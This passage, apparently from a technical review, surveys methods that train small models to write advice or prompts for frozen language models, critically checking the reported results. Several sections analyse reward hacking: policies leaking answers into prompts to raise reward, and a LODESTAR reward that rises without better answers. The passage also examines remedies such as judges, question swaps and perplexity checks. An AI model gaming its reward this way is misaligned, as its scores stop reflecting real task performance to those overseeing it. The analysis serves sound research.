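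To filter out such cases, the advisor calculates the probability of the task model's recorded reply with and without the advice in the prompt. If the two values are close, the advice probably had little influence, and training ignores the correction. For the remaining cases, a copy of the advisor that can see the corrections teaches the advisor that can't. The advisor may also choose to give no advice at a step. On a tool-use benchmark with Gemini and Claude as task models, this method scored 4.2 to 6.4 points higher than training on the final reward alone, as Advisor Models does. Keeping the same number of corrections at random did worse than the filter, so the gain doesn't come merely from training on fewer corrections.

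### A null result in mathematics

Asawa and colleagues also trained an advisor on 1,000 competition problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They used the three-step form, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy was 62% without the advisor and 65% with it. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the result is compatible with no effect. They tried several variants of the method, and none did much better.

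They suggest that advice can tell the task model a fact it doesn't know, but can't easily teach it to reason. For example, a sentence can tell the model what length a user prefers, but can't give it the ability to carry out a long derivation without a mistake. An advisor could still help by solving the problem itself, but a model with 7 billion weights can add little when the task model is at least as good at mathematics.

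### Moving an advisor to a stronger model

Training an advisor takes tens of thousands of calls to the task model, so it would be much cheaper to train with an inexpensive model and then use the advisor with an expensive one. Since the advice is in plain language, it can be given to any model.

| Task | New task model | Alone | With the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes (% correct) | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
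| Coding (average steps) | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Coding (average steps) | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Review length (reward) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The preference result is the easiest to explain, because Claude had no information about the preferred lengths and any capable model can follow an instruction to write ten words. For coding, GPT-5 already needed few steps, so the advisor had less room to reduce them. GPT-5 resolved 79.6% of the issues with the advisor and 78.4% without it, so taking fewer steps didn't lead to fewer correct fixes.

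The tax result is more surprising. Asawa and colleagues say that an advisor helps most with the model it trained on, but here GPT-5.2 gained 18.4 points and GPT-4.1 mini only 12. GPT-5.2 may be better at telling good advice from bad. The two models ended with different scores, so they can't have copied the same answers every time, although in the three-step form the advisor also responds to a different first attempt from each model. The difference between the two gains may also be luck, since it is only 8 answers out of 125 on the same 25 test problems.

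Two of the paper's headline figures need correcting. One is the 24.6% reduction in steps that the abstract attributes to Gemini 3 Pro, which is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 19.1 to 14.4). Advisor Models reduces Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3.

The other figure is a 71% improvement on taxes for GPT-5, which appeared in earlier versions of the paper and is still in its abstract on the ICML website. The current version tests GPT-5.2 instead, although its introduction still refers to GPT-5. It reports a rise from 67.2% to 85.6%, a relative gain of 27%. The different starting point accounts for much of the change. A relative gain of 71% is possible only from a score of 58% or lower, so GPT-5 must have started well below GPT-5.2. From 67.2%, even a perfect score would be a gain of only 49%. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the advisor became less useful.

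### What happens to other abilities

Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it worse at others. A frozen model can't lose abilities this way, but unsuitable advice might still make its answers worse. Asawa and colleagues tested this by using advisors on tasks they weren't trained for. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on mathematics problems showed no statistically significant change with either the review-length advisor or the one trained on styles of solution. In the second case, meeting a student's preferences didn't detectably make the solutions less correct. They later paired GPT-5 mini with the review-length advisor on MATH-500, Kalamang translation and a test of predicting what code will do, and again detected no loss.

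The first of these tests could have missed a moderate decline, because a 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of about 60% on 100 problems extends roughly 10 points in each direction.

The advice in these tests was also easy to ignore, because a capable model can recognize that a recommendation about the length of a review has no bearing on an equation. But the untrained tax advisor's advice was about the problem at hand, and GPT-4.1 mini made errors by following it. The task model's robustness to irrelevant advice therefore doesn't protect it from relevant but wrong advice, which an advisor might produce for an unfamiliar case within its own field.

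### Advice compared with direct training

If the task model's weights are available, researchers can train it directly instead of training an advisor. Asawa and colleagues compared the two approaches on Kalamang, with the open model Qwen2.5-7B as the task model and Qwen2.5-3B as its advisor.

| Method | chrF |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 31.2 |
| With a trained 3B advisor | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained directly | 42.4 |

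The advisor gained 7.8 points, about 70% of the 11.2 points gained by direct training. Direct training improved quickly and then slowed, while the advisor improved steadily. Both scores were still rising when the experiment ended, so more training might have narrowed the gap. Someone who can train the task model still has little reason to use an advisor for this task, since direct training did better and leaves only one model to run.

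The 70% is an encouraging estimate of how much an advisor can recover for a closed model, but it comes from a task unusually well suited to advice. A translation fits easily into a prompt, so the 3B model can pass almost everything it learns about Kalamang to the 7B model. In mathematics, direct reinforcement learning has produced large gains, but the advisor's effect on MATH-500 was too small to distinguish from zero.

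## GPS and test-time hints: keeping the answer out of the prompt

Putting the answer in the prompt, as Asawa and colleagues' tax advisor did, can be the easiest way for a policy to raise its reward. Whether this is harmful depends on the task model.

Suppose a policy can solve 60 of 100 questions by itself. It writes prompts for one of two task models, a weaker one that solves 40 of the questions alone and a stronger one that solves 80. Both copy any answer that appears in the prompt.

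| What the policy writes | Score with the weaker model | Score with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 80 |
| Hints about method | 50 | 85 |
| Its own answers | 60 | 60 |

With the weaker model, answers get a higher reward than hints, so training favours them. The score rises from 40 to 60, but the task model only copies the answers it is given. When the same policy is used with the stronger model, that model's score falls from 80 to 60.

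### How GPS works

Batorski and Swoboda (2025), in *GPS*, address this problem while training a policy to write per-question prompts for any task, including tasks it has not trained on. The policy and the task model are both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the policy is no smaller than the model it prompts.

The policy receives a question and a plain starting prompt, such as "Solve this riddle and return ONLY the integer answer". It reasons about them and writes an improved prompt, which the task model uses to answer the question. The policy earns 1 point if the answer is correct, or 2 points if the answer is a program that passes its tests. It also earns points for keeping to the required layout, and GRPO uses the total to update the policy. The training questions cover mathematics, programming and multiple-choice exams.

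At test time, GPS writes several prompts for each question and combines the task model's answers. For short answers it takes a majority vote, and for longer texts it keeps the output that has most in common with the others.

### The judge and the swap

Batorski and Swoboda try two remedies for leakage, separately and together. One is a judge, a frozen language model that checks whether each prompt contains the solution. If the judge finds the solution, the policy's reward drops by 1 point.

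In mathematics, this penalty cancels the point for a correct answer, so a prompt that leaks the answer scores no higher than a prompt without a leak that fails, and lower than one that succeeds. In programming, the penalty is too small. A prompt that contains a working program gains 2 points and loses 1, so it still scores higher than a prompt without a leak that fails. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains both the model that writes the hints and the model that receives them. It avoids this problem by giving every leaking hint a fixed negative reward. It also counts key intermediate calculations as leaks, whereas the GPS judge checks only for the solution.

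The other remedy is to swap the question the policy saw for other questions from the same task when scoring its prompt. The trainer does this with some probability, usually 10%. "The answer is 72" is useless for those other questions, but "check the units before you calculate" may still help.

A 10% swap probability is a weak deterrent if the policy is better at the task than the task model. In the example above, writing answers would score 0.9 × 60 = 54 with the weaker model, compared with 50 for hints, provided the hints work equally well on other questions. Hints would score higher only if the swap probability exceeded one in six. In GPS the two models are identical, so the policy gains little by answering for the task model, and 10% may be enough. The paper's pseudocode also sums the scores on the other questions instead of averaging them. If the real code does the same, swaps affect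 the reward more than their frequency suggests.

The swap also penalizes legitimate tailoring, such as a reminder to convert hours to minutes, which may help with one problem but be useless for the next.

### What the remedies cost

Batorski and Swoboda compared policies trained with and without the remedies on 2,000 new problems from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions. They used task models with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights. As in the example above, leakage did more harm with larger task models, while policies trained with either remedy benefited more from the increase in size.

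They also concede that the remedies make the policy somewhat worse at adapting to each question. The size of that loss is unclear outside mathematics, because the other experiments include no version without a remedy. Those experiments compare the remedies with each other and with a policy that never sees the question. SARI scores a simplified sentence from 0 to 100 by how well its changes match the changes people made.

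| Training | Subjective or objective (% correct) | Simplification (SARI) | Summarization (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% swap | 65.1 | 48.1 | 40.0 |
| 50% swap | 66.0 | 48.8 | 39.9 |
| Judge | 64.2 | 52.1 | 38.1 |
| Judge and 20% swap | 63.0 | 49.3 | 38.3 |
| Policy never sees the question | 70.4 | 44.1 | 36.9 |

Adding a 20% swap to the judge lowered the simplification score by 2.8 points and made little difference on the other tasks. A 50% swap did about as well as a 10% swap, so frequent swaps did not noticeably suppress useful tailoring on these tasks. Neither remedy is better overall, although on the GSM8K school word problems the 10% swap scored 87.6% and the judge scored 84.5%.

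Seeing the question helped with simplification and summarization but lowered the score by about five points on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. A single well-chosen instruction may work better for that task, since the boundary between the categories is the same for every sentence.

GPS scored 87.6% on GSM8K, the highest in the comparison. A hand-written prompt scored 78.2%, and PRL, an earlier method from the same group that trains one prompt per task, scored 86.2%. But GPS takes a vote over several prompts, and the paper gives no GSM8K score without the vote. On tasks outside its training, GPS nearly matched PRL in simplification (52.1 against 52.3) and came second to it in summarization (40.0 against 42.5). Its best average over seven classification datasets was 78.6%, close to the 78.3% for a set of human-written instructions and below PRL's 82.1%. These results are respectable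 given that PRL, unlike GPS, was trained on each of these tasks.

One of the published summarization prompts shows how the answer can still leak into the prompt. The conversation is about meeting for coffee, and the prompt asks for a summary that includes four points: the man invites the woman, she is enthusiastic, they discuss a particular café, and they agree on a time. These points already make up most of a summary. GPS never trained on summarization, so neither remedy had acted on prompts of this kind. Part of GPS's three-point advantage over the policy that never sees the question may therefore come from summaries that its own policy wrote into the prompts.

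### Measuring how predictable the answer becomes

A judge has to recognise a leak by reading the prompt. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, measure it instead. Their policy, based on Qwen3-4B, rewrites each question more clearly for a frozen model. A separate language model then calculates the perplexity of the correct answer, meaning how surprising its tokens are, after the original question and after the rewritten one. The policy loses part of its reward if

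perplexity after the original / perplexity after the rewrite > τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. If each token of the correct answer has a probability of 0.02 after the original question, the perplexity is 1/0.02 = 50. If the rewrite raises the probability to 0.5, the perplexity falls to 2 and the ratio is 25.

This test needs only one pass through a model and can detect an answer that the prompt implies without stating. But a good explanation also makes the right answer more predictable, so a threshold low enough to catch partial solutions would penalize the most helpful rewrites.

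The rewrites raised average scores on seven benchmarks by 5.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-70B, although the policy had trained only with Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion weights. The 70B model's gain doesn't rule out the possibility that the policy was supplying answers, because the 4B policy may well be better at mathematics than the 70B model, despite having less than a tenth as many weights. Even the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.2% on MATH-500 without rewrites, close to Llama-3.1-70B's 64.6%.

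### Test-Time Hinting

In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write hints for multiple-choice questions about photographs. The task models are Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano, which are available only as services.

The method depends on the three models making similar mistakes. Hou and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the errors into 12 categories, such as miscounting or misreading a sign. When two models got the same question wrong, their errors fell into the same category 71% to 76% of the time. A small model can therefore learn what kind of mistake a question is likely to cause, even if it can't reliably answer the question.

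For the warm start, GPT-5 is given a question, the correct answer and a task model's wrong answer, and writes a hint. Another GPT-5 call removes anything from the hint that reveals the answer, and the task model tries again. This repeats for up to three rounds. The researchers keep the hints that led to a correct answer and those that left a correct answer unchanged. The policy, Qwen3-VL-4B, then learns to write such hints from the image, the question and the task model's name.

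In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes eight hints for each question, and each hint goes to all three task models. The reward is the average of three scores, one per model:

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.5 |

Hou and colleagues average over three models so the policy can't exploit one model's quirks. They set the penalty for a failed repair at −0.5 because they expected −1 to make the hints too assertive.

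Under GRPO, only the differences between hints' scores on the same question matter. A right answer scores 1.5 points more than a wrong one if the model was wrong without the hint, and 1 point more if it was right. Suppose only Claude gets a question wrong without a hint. A hint that corrects Claude but misleads Gemini scores (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0, while a hint that changes nothing scores (−0.5 + 0 + 0)/3 = −0.17. The hint that misleads Gemini scores higher, although both hints leave two of the three models correct. If the penalty for an answer that stays wrong were −1 instead of −0.5, the gap would be larger.

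### Gains and harm

The main test has 1,145 questions from A-OKVQA, the dataset that also supplied the training questions. The first four columns of results give the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Task model | No hint | Untrained policy | Warm start only | Full training | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.3 | 79.5 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 49.4% | 6.0% |
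| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.9 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 90.6 | 61.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84.4 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 45.8% | 4.0% |

All three gains over the unaided model are statistically significant. The warm start provided most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Hou and colleagues say this addition comes largely from spoiling fewer right answers. That is true for Claude: reinforcement learning reduced the number of spoiled answers from 72 to 54, while the number of corrected answers fell slightly, from 125 to 123. With GPT-5 Nano, however, the fully trained policy corrected nine more wrong answers and spoiled only three fewer right ones.

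Stronger models gain less because they have fewer errors to correct. The accuracy of Claude 4.5 Opus, which the policy had not trained with, rose from 91.0% to 91.6%, as the hints corrected 39 answers and made 32 correct ones wrong. The hints did the most harm on VCR, a set of questions about film stills, where they changed 16% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's correct answers to wrong ones. Haiku's accuracy still rose by 3.3 points, because the hints corrected 660 answers and introduced only 493 errors.

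Hou and colleagues read 40 cases in which a hint had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Most often, the hint pointed to something prominent but irrelevant in the picture. Less often, the hint was sensible but the task model changed its answer anyway, or the hint mentioned details that weren't in the picture.

### Checking the hints for answers

Test-Time Hinting's reward doesn't penalize leakage. The method relies on the editor during the warm start, and on a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to what it learned in that stage. The editor revised 8.4% of first proposals, and the researchers discarded the 2.6% of hints that still broke its rules.

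After training, the researchers read 100 of the policy's hints and found none that gave away the answer, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as 3%. They also trained small text classifiers to predict the correct option without the image or the question. If hints contained the answer, a classifier given the hint and the four options should have beaten one given only the options. None did by a statistically significant margin.

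The published examples suggest a subtler kind of leakage, because in all three the hint contrasts the correct option with the one the model had wrongly chosen. In one example, a photograph shows three people in a fire engine, and the options are visitors, customers, firefighters and passengers. Claude wrongly chose firefighters. The hint begins by contrasting firefighters with visitors, the correct answer, and directs the model to the people's clothes rather than the lettering on the vehicle. A model guessing at random between those two options would be right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time among all four.

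The researchers selected these three examples from their successes, so they may be unrepresentative. If the pattern were common, the classifiers should have detected some sign of it, though a small classifier may be poor at matching a hint's wording to an option's. Counting how often the contrasted pair includes the correct answer would show whether the pattern is common.

### Prompt-R1: the small model gives the answer

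Leakage is a problem only if the task model is supposed to solve the task. In *Prompt-R1* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the small model, Qwen3-4B, gives the final answer. It sends a question to the large model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the reply and asks follow-up questions before answering. Its reward is F1, which measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. It gets this reward only if it has followed the required format, which includes writing something to the large model.

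The reward gives the policy no incentive to hide an answer in a prompt, but also none to use GPT-4o-mini's reply. The policy can send any text, ignore the reply and earn full reward by solving the problem alone. Liu and colleagues tested the trained system without GPT-4o-mini on 128 questions from each dataset. The table gives the number of exact answers.

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini alone | Prompt-R1 without GPT-4o-mini | Full Prompt-R1 |
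|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 107 | 122 | 125 |
| DAPO Math (harder mathematics) | 24 | 32 | 34 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (linked facts) | 43 | 53 | 62 |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | 33 | 11 | 36 |

In mathematics, the small model got almost all of the correct answers without help, and consulting GPT-4o-mini added two or three. On PopQA, the large model supplied most of the knowledge, but having the small model question it gained only three correct answers over asking it directly. The combination was most useful on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it clearly beat either model alone. The reward is the same in all four cases, so a high score doesn't show which model was responsible for it.

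### LODESTAR: rewarding doubt

In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) leave the correctness of the answer out of the reward. To answer a factual question, their system retrieves ten passages from Wikipedia, and a frozen Llama-3.1-8B answers from each one separately. The system keeps the answer whose first token Llama was most certain about, as measured by lowest entropy.

This rule fails when a passage is misleading, because a clear but irrelevant statement can make Llama confidently wrong. Hsu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to write one fixed text that goes after every passage. To prepare the training data, they used known answers and two judge models to label passages as misleading or supporting. If H is the average entropy for passages of each kind, the reward is

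S = (H_misleading − H_supporting) with the text − (H_misleading − H_supporting) without it

In one of the paper's examples, the text raises the entropy for a misleading passage from 0.0013 to 0.0121 and for a supporting passage from 0.0021 to 0.0039. The misleading passage's entropy minus the supporting passage's rises from −0.0008 to 0.0082, so S is 0.0090. The supporting passage now has the lower entropy, and the system picks the correct answer.

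Training produced a warning that the passage may be about a similar subject and may contain outdated or fictional information. The prompt presents this as an expert's analysis of the passage, although it is the same for every passage. The warning barely affected Llama's certainty when its answer was right, raising the entropy by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.258 when its answer was wrong. Llama evidently had some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which its certainty without the warning didn't show.

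Across five datasets, the text raised the average F1 score from 51.5 to 53.4 and cut the share of misleading passages chosen from 30.3% to 26.0%, compared with 28.9% for random choice. GEPA, the prompt search method that Asawa and colleagues used as a baseline, reached an F1 of only 51.6 with the same reward.

The policy can't leak answers because the same text is used for every question, but it can still raise the reward without improving any answer. The reward averages over all the misleading passages, while the system selects only the passage with the lowest entropy, so the policy also earns reward for adding doubt about a misleading passage that the system would never have chosen.

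The reward also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A text's effect also depends partly on the task model. Hsu and colleagues trained texts for three task models and tried each text with all three, on the training dataset and on the other four. Every text helped the model it was trained with, but in four of the twelve tests with a different model, the text lowered the F1 score, by up to 1.9 points.

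## PRewrite and Google's prompting policy: rewriting a whole instruction

LODESTAR adds one fixed warning to an existing prompt. Other systems train a policy to rewrite the whole instruction for a task. The rewritten instruction, like LODESTAR's warning, is the same for every question, so any gain has to come from abilities the task model already had or from information that applies to the whole task.

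### PRewrite

*PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) trained PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, to improve rough instructions for a frozen task model, which was either another copy of PaLM 2-S or the larger PaLM 2-L. The trained model, or policy, receives an instruction such as "Answer the question" and a general request to rephrase it or add requirements, but not the questions themselves. The task model then answers training questions with the new instruction, and PPO with a KL penalty updates the policy.

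After training, the policy can write its most likely instruction, or write ten and keep the one that does best on separate validation questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with PaLM 2-S as the task model.

| Task | Original instruction | Single rewrite | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 76.9 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 96.3 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
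| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 24.1 | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.9 | 52.0 | 53.6 |

The gain on SST-2 amounts to two or three of the 871 test sentences. The policy shortened a full task description to "sentiment classification", and PaLM 2-S did just as well with those two words.

The larger gains seem to come from simple changes. The original AG News instruction numbers the four categories, and the rewrite mainly removes the numbers. PaLM 2-S may sometimes have answered with a number instead of a category name. On Natural Questions, an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. The rewrite limits answers to 15 words and gives a two-word example, so some of the gain there probably comes from how the answers are formatted.

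On GSM8K, the original instruction was only the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark, which left a lot of room for improvement. The policy replaced it with "Provide a detailed solution to the problem." With PaLM 2-L, a different rewrite raised the score from 37.0% to 83.8%. Promptbreeder, a prompt search method, had reached 83.9% with the same model, so reinforcement learning did no better than search in this case.

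### What happened when the reward changed

Kong and colleagues trained the policy with four different rewards and tested the single rewrite from each.

| Reward | AG News | SST-2 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 84.5 | 96.5 | 29.3 |
| F1 | 84.5 | 96.6 | 30.6 |
| Perplexity of the correct answer | 60.1 | 95.8 | 12.7 |
| Perplexity and F1 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 32.3 |

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the correct answer is "James Potter" and the model writes "his father James Potter", the answer scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1. The policy therefore gets a higher reward when the model's answer is nearly correct than when it is useless.

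The perplexity reward is higher when an instruction makes the correct answer more probable. Used alone, it produced worse instructions than the originals on AG News and Natural Questions. An instruction might raise the correct answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.30 while a wrong answer has 0.50, which improves the reward even though the task model still writes the wrong answer. Combining perplexity with F1, which depends on what the model writes, gave the best score on Natural Questions.

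### PRL and its invented examples

*PRL* (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025), the predecessor of GPS, used GRPO and had the policy reason before writing each prompt. The policy and the task model are both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each dataset gets its own policy. At each step the policy writes four prompts, and the task model tries them on a random sample of training examples. Every 100 steps, the trainer tests new prompts on a validation set and saves the best one so far.

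During training, the policy began to put worked examples in its prompts, although the reward didn't require them. For film reviews, its best prompt after 100 steps was a plain instruction. By step 1,200, the prompt also had two invented review sentences with their labels. On Subj, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, removing the examples cut accuracy from 78.0% to 66.8%. On three review datasets, it fell by 1.4 points or less. Examples may help more on Subj because its boundary between opinion and fact is hard to state in words. The policy invents the sentences but earns more reward for the ones that convey this boundary, so information from the training labels still gets into the prompt.

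PRL averaged 82.1% over seven classification datasets, one point higher than the best search method. It scored 44.4% on MATH-500, about four points higher than the best search method. Other search methods beat it slightly on GSM8K and by two points on summarization.

Much of PRL's advantage comes from saving the best prompt during training. When Batorski and colleagues chose only among prompts from the end of training, the classification average fell to 79.5%, below the best search method, and accuracy on Subj dropped by nearly ten points.

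The policy can be smaller than the task model. A policy with 3 billion weights scored 74.6% on Subj, compared with 76.9% for one with 7 billion. When the 7-billion-weight policy wrote prompts for a task model with 32 billion weights, accuracy on film reviews rose from 90.2% to 92.5%.

PRL scored 29.3% on GSM8K when its prompts allowed only the final number as an answer, and 86.2% when Qwen could write out its working. PRewrite's large gains on GSM8K probably also come from letting the model write out its working, since its rewrites ask for a solution with steps or detail. Batorski and colleagues tried RLPrompt's published five-token prompts on Qwen too. Those prompts averaged 63.9%, against 80.4% for PRL's under the same scoring, although they did better on Subj. Much of the gibberish evidently loses its effect on a modern chat model.

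### Google's prompting policy

*RLPE* (2026), a later system, groups PRewrite and PRL with methods that write prompts from task descriptions or labelled examples. These methods reward the policy for good prompts but never show it the task model's mistakes. In May 2026, Google Research released a system that does show the policy these mistakes (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026, *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*).

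The policy is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the task model is the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third model acts as a critic. The policy's standing instructions include solved examples of the task and tell it to write any specialised facts from them into the prompt. The policy also reads from a buffer of earlier prompts, each stored with its reward and written critiques of the task model's answers.

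The buffer starts with one prompt for each task. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The trainer picks a task and draws a sample of records from its buffer.
2. The policy reads them and writes several new prompts.
3. The task model answers a sample of training questions with each prompt. The prompt's reward is the average score.
4. The critic compares the wrong answers with the correct ones and describes what went wrong.
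5. The trainer stores each prompt whose reward is within a margin ε of the best in the batch, along with its critiques.
6. GRPO updates the policy using the rewards of all the new prompts.

For example, if four prompts earn 0.55, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.75 and ε is 0.05, the trainer stores the last two. With ε = 0 it would store only the best. The trainer compares prompts only within a batch, so even a poor batch adds a prompt to the buffer. Sayana and colleagues call the buffer contrastive because it holds both successes and failures. Since the rule excludes the weakest prompts in each batch, many of the recorded failures are questions answered wrongly even with a relatively good prompt.

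Kong and colleagues partly credited the KL penalty for PRewrite's readable prompts. The Google system also has a KL penalty, but changing the penalty's weight made little difference to performance, and the prompts were readable in every experiment. A policy that starts as a capable language model may need little regularization to keep its prompts readable.

### Why critiques carry more than a score

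A score on 40 right-or-wrong questions has 41 possible values, so it carries at most 5.4 bits of information. It may show that 15 answers were wrong, but not which ones or why. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a prompt several hundred words long. A critique, by contrast, can point out that the task model copied an error from the question, and the policy can respond by adding a warning to its next prompt.

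*GEPA* (2025) similarly argues that, in prompt search, a model can learn more from written reflection than from sparse numerical rewards. Sayana and colleagues use both kinds of feedback. They also argue formally that the critiques greatly increase the information available about the best prompt, but they assume the central inequality, so their case depends on their experiments.

The buffer is also meant as a faster substitute for repeated reflection. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model makes an attempt, reflects on the feedback and tries again within one round of training. For prompt writing, each extra attempt would require waiting for the task model again. The buffer spreads the process over many training steps, so a critique from one step can inform a prompt in a later one. Sayana and colleagues don't compare the two approaches experimentally, but they compare training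 with and without the buffer on two tasks.

| Task | Score without buffer | Score with buffer | Steps without buffer | Steps with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck Languages | 88.7% | 91.3% | 195 | 102 |
| Disambiguation QA | 62.5% | 65.4% | 180 | 75 |

Training converged 1.9 times faster in steps on one task and 2.4 times faster on the other. The final scores barely differ, since the 2.6-point gap on the Dyck test is about one question. The step counts also leave out the critic's work. The policy's buffer also contains earlier prompts and their scores, and a version without the critiques would have shown how much of the speed came from them.

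### Results on reasoning tasks

The reasoning tasks come from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to be difficult for recent models. In Dyck Languages, the model looks for the first mistake in a worked solution to a bracket puzzle. In Web of Lies, it works out who is telling the truth from what people say about one another. In Disambiguation QA, it works out what the pronouns in a sentence refer to. The table gives percentages correct with 95% confidence intervals.

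| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck Languages | 63.3 ± 13 | 79.2 ± 8 | 91.3 ± 6 |
| Web of Lies | 52.5 ± 8 | 67.5 ± 9 | 90.1 ± 7 |
| Disambiguation QA | 57.1 ± 17 | 63.9 ± 17 | 65.4 ± 16 |

A language model had already improved the starting prompt using a task description and examples, so it is a fairer baseline than PRewrite's single word. GEPA started from the same prompt.

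The intervals are wide because the benchmark has only 200 questions each for Dyck Languages and Web of Lies, and 120 for Disambiguation QA. Sayana and colleagues set some aside for training and validation, which left fewer than 50 test questions for each of the first two tasks and fewer still for the third. Even so, the improvements over the starting prompt on the first two tasks are too large to be chance. The policy's lead over GEPA is also statistically significant on both, more clearly on Web of Lies, but the two methods are indistinguishable on Disambiguation QA.

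The largest gain, on Web of Lies, came without the buffer, so critiques did not cause it. On Dyck Languages, the policy without the buffer already reached 88.7%. Reinforcement learning from scores alone therefore produced most of the improvement on both tasks.

### Tool use

Sayana and colleagues also used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline by calling software tools. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. They removed the simulated customer and put all the necessary details in the first message, so these scores aren't comparable with ordinary τ-bench results. They trained this policy without the buffer too.

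| Domain | Starting prompt | GEPA | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 82.6% | 91.3% |
| Airline | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% |

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these results. The retail percentages match 17, 19 and 21 successes in 23 tasks. If the test was that small, the trained prompt solved four more tasks than the starting prompt and two more than GEPA's. Even if it solved every task the starting prompt solved, a four-to-none split would occur by chance one time in eight. Consistent gains across the two domains make a real improvement more plausible, but the lead over GEPA could easily be luck.

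### Transfer to other task models

The Dyck prompt trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash also went to a weaker and a stronger model.

| Task model | Starting prompt | Trained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 80.0% |

With the trained prompt, Flash did better than the more expensive Pro did with the starting prompt. Sayana and colleagues take Pro's improvement as a sign that the instructions are general and not tailored to Flash. But the scores for Flash-Lite and Pro are consistent with a test of 40 questions, on which Flash-Lite would have gained only two questions and Pro three. Pro also scored 11 points below Flash with the trained prompt, after scoring 9.5 points above it with the starting prompt, so at least some of the benefit appears specific to Flash.

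The policy is a trained version of Flash-Lite, but the ordinary version's low score shows that it could not reliably follow the procedure the policy wrote. Describing how to check a bracket sequence is evidently easier than checking one without making a mistake.

### How the Dyck prompt changed

A Dyck question contains a sequence of brackets and a list of numbered thoughts from a model that was trying to close them. The usual method keeps a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open. An opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and a matching closing bracket removes it. Thoughts 1 and 2 set up the method, so the first bracket appears in Thought 3. For the sequence ( { } ( a faulty solution might continue like this:

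| Thought | Bracket | Stack in the solution | Correct stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ( | ( | ( |
| 4 | { | ( { | ( { |
| 5 | } | ( { | ( |
| 6 | ( | ( { ( | ( ( |

The first mistake is in Thought 5, which should have removed the curly bracket. Thought 6 follows correctly from a stack that was already wrong, so a model that relies on the written stacks may not notice the problem. Kazemi and colleagues examined cases in which four models picked the wrong step in a faulty solution. In about 95% or more of these cases, each model chose a step after the first mistake.

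The full prompts in the appendix differ less than Sayana and colleagues' description suggests. They describe the prompt as changing from a passive "Expert Persona" to a "State Auditor" that tracks the brackets itself.

| Training step | Score | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | Expert role; stack rules; instruction to simulate the stack and compare it with each thought |
| 50 | 82% | Adds a formula that matches each bracket to its thought number, and separate checks of the bracket and the stack |
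| 120 | 91.2% | Adds repeated warnings to take brackets only from the original sequence, never from the thoughts |

The prompt at step 0 already gave Flash the rules and the bracket-tracking procedure, and the final prompt still opens by calling the model an expert. Training made the procedure harder to misapply. The rise from 63% to 91% is therefore good evidence that Flash already had the ability but wasn't using it reliably.

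It is less clear which sentences made the difference. Sayana and colleagues credit the warnings against trusting the thoughts. But GEPA's prompt also contains an instruction to treat the model's own stack as the source of truth, the same numbering formula, and a warning against continuing from an incorrect stack. The prompts also require different answers when there is no mistake, "No" in the policy's prompt and "No mistakes" in GEPA's. If the scoring required an exact match, this difference alone could have lowered GEPA's score by several points. Testing each prompt with individual sentences removed or exchanged would help settle the question.

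### Information about the task

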